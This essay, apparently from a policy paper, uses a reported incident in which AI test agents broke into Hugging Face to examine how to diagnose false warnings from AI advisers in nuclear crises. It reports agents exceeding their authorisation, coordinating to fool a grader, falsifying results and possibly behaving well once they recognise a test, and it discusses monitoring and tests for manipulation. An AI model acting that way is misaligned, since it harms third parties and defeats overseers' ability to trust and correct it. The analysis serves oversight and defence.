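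Outsiders have since traced other activity to OpenAI's agents. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026), an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence in September that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. Two outside experts agreed. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public. These researchers already knew what the agents' activity looked like because both companies had published detailed accounts of it, whereas Hugging Face had no such pattern to compare with in mid-July.

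Outsiders would have found it much harder to show that nobody had ordered the attack. The best evidence was OpenAI's instructions to the models and the models' written reasoning, both of which OpenAI held. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were still pressing OpenAI for details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Working out who did it had taken about a week, but OpenAI did not publish its full report explaining why until 26 August, 36 days after its admission.

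The explanation changed in that time. Hugging Face and OpenAI at first said the models had tried to steal the answers to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then examined the models' behaviour. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that most of the agents focused more on learning how the test's automated grader worked, so that they could fool it, than on stealing the answers.

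Even this investigation had to rely on OpenAI, the company under investigation. The researchers spent six days there and worked from about 1,300 transcripts it supplied. They could not question the main model, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The agents had falsified commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the researchers found were small trials intended to deceive the grader rather than people, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

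### If the models had been Chinese

Schneier, a security expert, says the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the models had come from a Chinese company. That seems right. American investigators would have found the company's server name in the logs. They would also have seen that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and reached Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, which looks like espionage. If the company had then explained that its models were only trying to cheat in a test, this would have sounded like a weak excuse, even though it was true.

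To check the excuse, American investigators would have needed the access that METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. Beijing might refuse it for reasons unrelated to guilt, such as protecting trade secrets. American officials who had already decided that "China did it" might treat the company's nationality as proof that the government had given an order.

OpenAI could also confess fairly safely, since it risked lawsuits and embarrassment but not military retaliation. A government whose AI had attacked a nuclear rival would have much more to fear from confessing.

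The exchange of 20 July suggests a use for the planned AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing. OpenAI and Hugging Face could each compare a technical detail with what they had already found, so neither had to take the other's word. If two governments could do the same with a server name or a stolen password, the result would be much more persuasive than a denial.

### Did the models "go rogue"?

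News coverage typically said that the AI had gone rogue, as in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) that people had switched off the safeguards and that the AI had "followed specific instructions", so talk of a rogue AI shifted blame away from the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said in the same article that the AI "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell".

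There is a lot of evidence of human error. OpenAI ran a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board came from those 198. OpenAI later found that running a model with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also missed warnings. One of its teams had noticed an agent using such a message board in late May, and after a security alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

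But Cools was wrong to say that the models followed their instructions. The instructions told each agent to use a particular flaw in one target program, and said that any other approach would fail. The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. A few refused on ethical grounds.

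OpenAI (2026) first explained the behaviour on 21 July, describing the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and saying they had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. This explanation fits many of the agents, but some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. By 26 August OpenAI was calling the behaviour misaligned, which is the better description.

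The agents had also made an honest mistake. Most of them already had the correct answer to their task, obtained by cheating. They believed the grader would read their transcripts and reject an answer reached in the wrong way, so they looked for information about the grader at Hugging Face. OpenAI's grader made no such check, and they could have submitted their answers and passed without the break-in.

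This mistake helps to separate error from misalignment. If someone had told the agents how the grader worked, many would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. They would still have cheated, because the correction would have changed their plan but not their aim. An AI adviser could also be both mistaken and misaligned. Suppose it wanted generals to rate its briefings highly and wrongly believed that they disliked uncertainty. Correcting that belief might improve the next briefing, but the adviser would still be trying to get high ratings.

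The intrusion was therefore a case of misalignment that human errors allowed to escalate. The models were "rogue" in the sense that nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, but the word is misleading if it implies that their aim was to harm the company. Cools's point about responsibility still holds, because OpenAI is answerable for what its models do in its tests. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under America's computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped.

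A leader choosing a response needs to know what caused an incident more urgently than who is to blame for it. Threatening to retaliate might restrain a hostile state, but it would not have affected agents trying to pass a test. OpenAI stopped the agents by blocking the test on 20 July and shutting down the models responsible over the following days.

### A week for attribution, minutes for a launch

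Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI made the connection seven days later, on 20 July. RAND's scenario also allowed a week. A missile flight takes about half an hour, so attribution this slow can't inform a decision to launch on warning. That decision has to rest, as in 1979, on whether any missiles are coming. Attribution matters more in a crisis that lasts for days, when leaders must decide whether to mobilise, accuse a rival or ask it for help.

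The owner of an AI system can sometimes be much faster. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' written reasoning was not running on this test, but the company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they don't yet know the cause. A government could adopt the same rule for an AI adviser, but not for its early-warning radars, because staff can manage without the adviser for a while.

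RAND's scenario and the Hugging Face intrusion both concern cyberattacks, which leave different evidence from bad advice. Hugging Face's investigators could reconstruct about 17,600 separate actions. An adviser that misleads a president may leave only a briefing with one fact missing, and perhaps nobody would realise there was anything to investigate. But a government that runs its own adviser would be in OpenAI's position rather than Hugging Face's. If it had kept the adviser's instructions, sources and written reasoning, it could start reading them within minutes of becoming suspicious. OpenAI had such records throughout July, but learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords.

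## Warning signs and remedies compared across the cases

Records like OpenAI's help only if staff know what to look for. The table compares the three routes and splits unintended error into two columns, because an AI responds very differently to questions about a misread figure than to questions about a sycophantic answer.

| | Misreading or invention | Sycophancy | Hostile deception | Misaligned manipulation |
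|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the distortion enters | A sensor, the data or the model | The wording of the request | The material that people or the adviser read | The model's choice and wording of facts |
| Whom it benefits | Nobody | Nobody, though it pleases the asker | The state behind it | The model's own aim |
| Does the answer vary with the asker? | Only at random | Yes, towards the asker's view | Very little | The arguments may vary, but not the direction |
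| Does it survive removal of one source? | Not if that source was faulty | Usually | Often not, unless the forger planted several | Usually, because the model finds other support |
| How does it react to checks? | It persists until someone corrects it | It gives way to whoever is asking | The state sends better forgeries once it knows the check | The model finds new arguments, or behaves well while it recognises a test |
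| Remedy that works best | Original data from a different kind of sensor | Neutral questions that hide the leader's view | Tracing each report to its origin | Withdrawing the model and rereading its sources without it |
| Remedy that fails | Asking the same system again | Asking a second model the same leading question | A second model that reads the same forgery | Correcting one answer at a time |

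A compromised adviser behaves much like the one described in the last column, except that its aim benefits the state that altered it, and training records may show how it acquired that aim.

To test whether a warning depends on one source, staff delete a report from the adviser's material and ask again in a fresh session. If the warning disappears, staff know which report to trace, though the warning may still be true.

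Real cases won't always fit one column. A forged report may do more damage if a sycophantic adviser gives it too much weight because the president already expects an attack. A single false sentence can fit several columns. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that overstates the evidence for an anxiety supplement, perhaps from ignorance, to agree with the user, or to pursue an objective of its own. To tell these explanations apart, investigators have to change the conditions and see whether the answer changes.

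### How each cause reacts to a test

An honest error can't adapt to a test, so a check that caught it last year should catch it next year, and publishing the check does no harm. A hostile state adapts to the tests it knows about. A misaligned model may adapt to the tests it recognises, and it can learn about them without espionage because staff have to show it a test to run one.

Staff should therefore keep some of their checks secret from other states. Secrecy does little against a misaligned model, which will behave normally only if the test looks like ordinary work. To make tests look ordinary, software could take real requests that the adviser has already answered and send them again in fresh sessions, with the opposite framing or with one report missing. The adviser would find fewer of the clues that give away an invented scenario, but everyday requests don't show how it would behave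 in a nuclear crisis.

Staff who search enough answers for signs of a hidden aim will find some by chance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The system will trade illegally and deny it a quarter of the time, even though it has no aim to deceive anyone.

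To distinguish deception from error, Shkolnikov compares falsehoods that bring an advantage, such as denying a trade that made money, with falsehoods that don't, such as confessing to a trade that never happened. Suppose an adviser has left out 40 important reports. Carelessness is a good explanation if 20 of the omissions helped the case for a strike and 20 hurt it, but not if 36 helped and 4 hurt. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found apparent deception with no mechanism favoring advantageous falsehoods behind it, but also cases where a model's preference for a false answer depended on what the recipient knew.

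### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI adviser warns a president during a serious crisis that a rival will attack within hours. Before any checks, staff put the chance that the warning is true at 60%. They give 30% to unintended error, 9% to hostile deception and 1% to misaligned manipulation.

They first ask the adviser again with the framing reversed, as if the president were sure that no attack was coming, and the warning survives. Suppose a true warning would survive this 95% of the time, and a warning caused by deception or manipulation 90% of the time. An error would survive only 40% of the time, because sycophantic warnings usually disappear. To update the odds, staff multiply each starting probability by the matching figure:

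- true warning: 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.570
- unintended error: 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120
- hostile deception: 0.09 × 0.90 = 0.081
- misaligned manipulation: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009

The four results add up to 0.78, and dividing each by 0.78 turns them back into probabilities. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

Staff then look at satellite and radio data that the adviser has not processed. The data show no crews fuelling missiles and no submarines leaving port, which contradicts the warning. Suppose staff would find such a contradiction 5% of the time if the warning were true, and 80% of the time if it were false for any of the three reasons.

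| Explanation | At the start | After the warning survives reversed framing | After independent sensors contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning is true | 60% | 73% | 15% |
| Unintended error | 30% | 15% | 49% |
| Hostile deception | 9% | 10% | 33% |
| Misaligned manipulation | 1% | 1% | 4% |

The warning is now probably false. Honest error is the most likely cause, but its probability is still just under 50%. The sensor readings did not help distinguish error from hostile deception or AI manipulation, because the sensors would contradict a false warning equally often whatever had caused it. More data of the same kind would make the president more confident that no attack was coming, but would not change the relative probabilities of the three causes.

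In the middle column, confidence in a warning that was probably false rose from 60% to 73% after the adviser passed the reversed-framing test. That result would have misled staff who stopped testing there, leaving them worse off than if they had run no test.

To separate the causes, staff need a test whose likely result depends on the cause. They could remove the intercepted order that the adviser relied on most and see whether the warning disappears. Suppose it would disappear for 20% of true warnings, 30% of errors, 80% of hostile deceptions and 10% of misaligned manipulations. If it does disappear, the probability of hostile deception rises to about 60% and that of error falls to 33%. If it stays, error is the most likely cause at 61%, and misaligned manipulation is still at only 6%.

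### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

People will disagree about the starting odds, particularly for misaligned manipulation, so the table repeats the two original checks with different starting odds. Each cell gives the chances of a true warning, error, hostile deception and misaligned manipulation, in that order.

| Starting point | Before the checks | After both checks |
|---|---|---|
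| The original example | 60 / 30 / 9 / 1% | 15 / 49 / 33 / 4% |
| Staff who distrust AI much more | 60 / 20 / 10 / 10% | 12 / 27 / 30 / 30% |
| A quiet period with no crisis | 5 / 90 / 4 / 1% | 1 / 88 / 9 / 2% |
| A president already convinced of an attack | 90 / 7 / 2.5 / 0.5% | 49 / 26 / 21 / 4% |

Assuming at the start that misaligned manipulation is ten times as likely completely changes the probable cause, but it hardly changes the probability that the attack is real. Officials who disagree strongly about the dangers of AI could therefore still agree not to strike. How sure the president already was of an attack matters far more. A president who was 90% sure beforehand would still think an attack about as likely as not after seeing the same evidence.

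The calculation also assumes that, for each explanation, the result of one check does not affect the chance of the other result. This could easily be false for errors. Those that survive reversed framing are mostly misreadings, and a misreading that began with a faulty sensor might show up in the second check too. If the sensors would contradict these surviving errors only half the time, hostile deception becomes the most likely cause, at 40% compared with 37% for error.

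The sensors must also be independent of the adviser. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Operators can assess threats faster because they no longer have to consult separate systems. But an officer who checks an adviser against a combined picture that the adviser has also read does not get 300 independent checks. Suppose the second check in the example had confirmed the warning. If independent sensors confirm 95% of true warnings and 20% of false ones, confidence rises from 73% to 93%. If the sensors share the adviser's fault and confirm 90% of false warnings, confidence rises only to 74%.

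All these figures are invented, and better ones would be hard to get. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train AI systems on. There have also been too few to measure how often each kind of false warning occurs. Governments can measure some of the other figures in exercises, and the most valuable is how often their sensors would miss a real attack. If a rival could hide its preparations 30% of the time instead of 5%, the chance that a warning was true after both checks would be about 50% instead of 15%.

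### Heuer's method for comparing explanations

Intelligence analysts already have a method for weighing several explanations at once. Richards Heuer describes it in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts from 1978 to 1986. The method is the book's best-known technique and has eight steps. Analysts list every reasonable explanation, then the evidence and arguments for and against each, and put them in a grid. They drop evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations and try to disprove each explanation. They then check how far the result depends on a few pieces of evidence, report how likely each explanation is, and name future events that would change their minds.

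The central idea is diagnostic value, meaning how well a piece of evidence helps distinguish one explanation from another. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is. A fluent and confident briefing fits every column of the comparison table, so it has no diagnostic value, whereas an answer that follows the asker's opinion has a lot. The chapter also asks what analysts should be seeing if an explanation were true, and why they might not be seeing it. In the worked example, the absence of expected submarine movements was the most important evidence.

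Heuer wanted analysts to keep an explanation until they had disproved it, and used enemy deception as the example. A well-planned deception leaves little evidence, so a lack of evidence isn't a good reason to rule deception out, at least before a systematic search. The same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI adviser.

But this creates a problem for the method's rough scoring rule, which ranks the explanation with the least evidence against it first. Almost any fact is consistent with a sufficiently clever deceiver. If the sensors show an attack, the deceiver could have faked the data, and if they show nothing, the deceiver could be hiding something. Deception could therefore rank first simply because nothing counts against it. The chapter calls its ranking only a first approximation and suggests that analysts can instead ask how probable each item of evidence would be under each explanation,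 as in the worked example. An explanation that allows for every possible result then gets less credit for the one that occurred.

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, worried that Heuer's original method could make analysts easier to deceive. Analysts naturally ask how well the evidence fits a suspicion, but forget to ask how often they would see it if the suspicion were wrong. In their example, Stech and Elsässer treat the detection of krypton gas in a country as a sign of a nuclear weapons programme. But companies also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, so detecting it proves much less in a country full of pipelines. A government that wanted to frighten its neighbours could also release some on purpose. Stech and Elsässer therefore added false-positive rates to Heuer's grid.

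Stech and Elsässer also distinguish a local fault from a coordinated deception. If a satellite image doesn't show a base, that image alone may not reveal whether the cause is fog or a smokescreen. Over several days and several kinds of sensor, fog should come and go with the weather, while a smokescreen should appear whenever there is something to hide. Staff could look for the same difference in an adviser's mistakes. Stech and Elsässer illustrated their method with what the Japanese navy might have worked out before the Battle of Midway in 1942, but did not test it on analysts facing a live deception.

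Experiments on Heuer's own method have been discouraging. In one, 50 British intelligence analysts used 12 clues to judge which of four invented tribes a detained person belonged to. Half had just trained in the method and had to use it. Their probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained one. Another British experiment found that the method had no significant effect on confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

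The trained analysts were much better at recognising which clues were informative, but their probability estimates were no better. Rescaling everyone's figures to total 100% cut the average error by about a third, and a crisis staff could easily do the same. The analysts were told that all the clues were truthful, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method would perform against a forger or a misaligned adviser. The grid still seems useful as a record of what staff considered, but they should not treat its score as the answer.

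### Can suspicion make things worse?

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argued that telling analysts to be more alert to deception often doesn't help. He drew on Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed.

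In ten of Whaley's cases, the target got hold of detailed attack plans in advance. Five sets were forged and five were real. The targets believed all five forgeries and rejected four of the five real plans, so they were right only once. A collection of surprises probably leaves out many occasions when the target judged correctly, so the usual record may be better. But the cases show that people can be both too trusting of forgeries and too suspicious of genuine documents.

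Analysts who suspect deception doubt all their evidence and rely more on what they already expected. If a forger has supplied what they expected, they will keep the forgery and throw out the true reports that contradict it. Suspicion can also lead analysts to dismiss good news. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely a trick to cover preparations for an attack, but the offer was genuine.

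People tend to see a plan behind other governments' actions and to overlook blunders and accidents. Heuer notes that deception is a satisfying explanation because it makes confusing events look orderly. Misaligned AI may become a similarly satisfying explanation, since it would account for any mistake an adviser made.

Heuer suggested a counterdeception staff, a small group of analysts responsible for testing whether an enemy was deceiving them. It would help most where the evidence was too complex for one analyst to argue both sides. Heuer warned against letting the group become an elite or a permanent devil's advocate. He did not test the idea, and supported it only by analogy with existing counterintelligence units. A group that only looks for deception will probably find too much of it. When the adviser is an AI, the same group should also have to make the best case that the AI made an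 ordinary mistake.

### When a second model helps

How well a second AI model checks the first depends on how independent their mistakes are. Suppose each model is wrong about 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong when they agree is about 1%. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, that chance is more than 6%, and staff may be far more confident than that justifies.

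CNAS advises agencies that use AI in sensitive work to consider buying from at least two independent developers. A model that dominated national security work would be a single point of failure if it were misaligned. CNAS adds that a model used to check another must be about as capable, since a much weaker one could miss a well-constructed argument or be persuaded by it.

Buying models from two developers helps most against a misaligned or compromised model, because two companies are less likely to produce the same hidden aim. It helps less with sycophancy, which both developers may have trained into their models by relying on human approval. It does not protect against a forged report that both models read. The developers may also have collected the same propaganda from the web or bought data from the same contractor. A government should therefore check what the two models share before treating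 their advice as independent, and should give the second model the original reports instead of the first model's summary.

Two good models will sometimes disagree, and a hurried staff may choose the answer that suits the president. Someone should find the fact on which the two answers depend and check it in the original source. A majority vote among models would only select the most common mistake.

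An AI adviser should never be the sole judge of its own evidence. If it rates the reliability of the reports that support its conclusion, any fault in the conclusion may affect the ratings too. Its later explanations are also unreliable. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a user tells a model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model may say 7, but this doesn't show that it had chosen any number before the question. Similarly, an adviser that later explains why it warned of an attack may be composing the reason only then. The written reasoning it saved when it gave the warning is better evidence, though it can be incomplete or misleading.

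### Remedies with side effects

Withdrawing a suspect adviser doesn't undo the effect of the advice it has already given. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received false scores. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were unrelated to their performance, participants still judged their ability by them. A president who has spent a day reading that war is coming may similarly stay convinced after learning that the adviser was faulty. Someone who has not read the adviser's briefings should therefore write a new assessment from the original reports.

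A rival could also exploit a rule that staff must withdraw any suspect adviser. If it couldn't corrupt a good adviser, it could try to make the adviser look corrupt, perhaps by leaking a forged report that it had altered the adviser. The government would then lose a good adviser during the crisis. It could reduce the damage by keeping a tested replacement from another developer and having staff regularly practise working without AI.

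More information isn't always a remedy either. Heuer cites research in which extra information generally made people more confident but not more accurate, because they fitted it into what they already believed. An AI adviser can produce fifty more facts supporting a warning in a few seconds, but they are less useful than one piece of evidence that would look different if the warning were false.

Tests run before a crisis also have gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes testing AI in American nuclear command systems to measure how often a model invents facts, whether operators trust it too much when they are tired or under pressure, and how well it withstands simulated attacks. These tests cover error and hostile interference well. None of the three checks for an aim that the model acquired in training,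 although the proposal's list is explicitly not exhaustive.

CNAS would fill that gap by having people play a misaligned model, with the same access as the real one, and try to do harm without the safeguards catching them. For a nuclear adviser, an officer could write slanted briefings and see whether colleagues noticed. The best briefings would mislead without false statements, because existing tests are weak on this kind of deception. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all tested for false statements, only 18% tested for omissions, and three touched on true statements that mislead through their framing.

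### What cannot wait for a diagnosis

A president with ten minutes to decide can't trace a video or audit a model, and doesn't need to know why a warning is false, so these warning signs and remedies may be useless in a real emergency.

The objection holds for the first ten minutes. In the worked example, the case against striking depended on the total chance that the warning was false, not on how that chance was divided among the causes. Three precautions make sense immediately because they help against a false alarm whatever its cause: delaying any irreversible step, looking for confirmation in data the adviser hasn't touched, and contacting the rival directly.

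Sensor data should come first because it bears directly on whether an attack is happening. Software could run the reversed-framing test within a minute, but nobody should wait for the result. Staff should also immediately save the adviser's instructions, sources, answers and written reasoning, since this takes almost no time and investigators may not be able to recover them later.

A call to the rival is worth making even though the rival may lie, because the rival can agree to steps that an attacker would probably refuse. A denial alone is weak evidence. If 90% of attackers and 98% of innocent governments would issue one, a denial would lower the chance of a real attack in the worked example only from 15% to 13%. But if the rival agreed to bring its missile launchers back into view of satellites, which an innocent government might do half the time and an attacker only 5% of the time, the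 chance would fall below 2%. The caller should ask about the rival's forces without mentioning the report that caused the alarm, because if the rival forged the report, mentioning it would reveal that the forgery had worked.

Delay protects a leader from a false alarm but not from false reassurance. If a rival has altered an adviser to play down its preparations, or forged evidence that its troops are going home, delay helps the rival. Su and colleagues note that greater reliance on AI may increase the risk of missed attacks as well as false alarms. Independent data can expose both, so staff should check calm reports too. Even the 15% chance of attack in the worked example is about one in seven, so a president should keep watching and make sure the country could still retaliate. Su and colleagues also suggest that AI could give leaders more time by detecting an attack sooner, but this would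 help only if leaders used the extra minutes for checking.

Once the immediate danger has passed, staff have to decide over the next few hours whether they can keep using the adviser, which depends on what caused the suspect advice. They can ask the same question several times in neutral and reversed wording, remove sources one by one, trace the most important report to its origin and give the original material to another developer's model. If the answers change to match the asker's views, they can keep the adviser and hide the president's views from it. If one forged report explains the warning, they can remove it and look for others from the same source. If the warning returns with new arguments after every correction, they should stop using the adviser.

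Finding out who planted a forgery or altered a model takes longer still, and accusations and retaliation should normally wait for that work.
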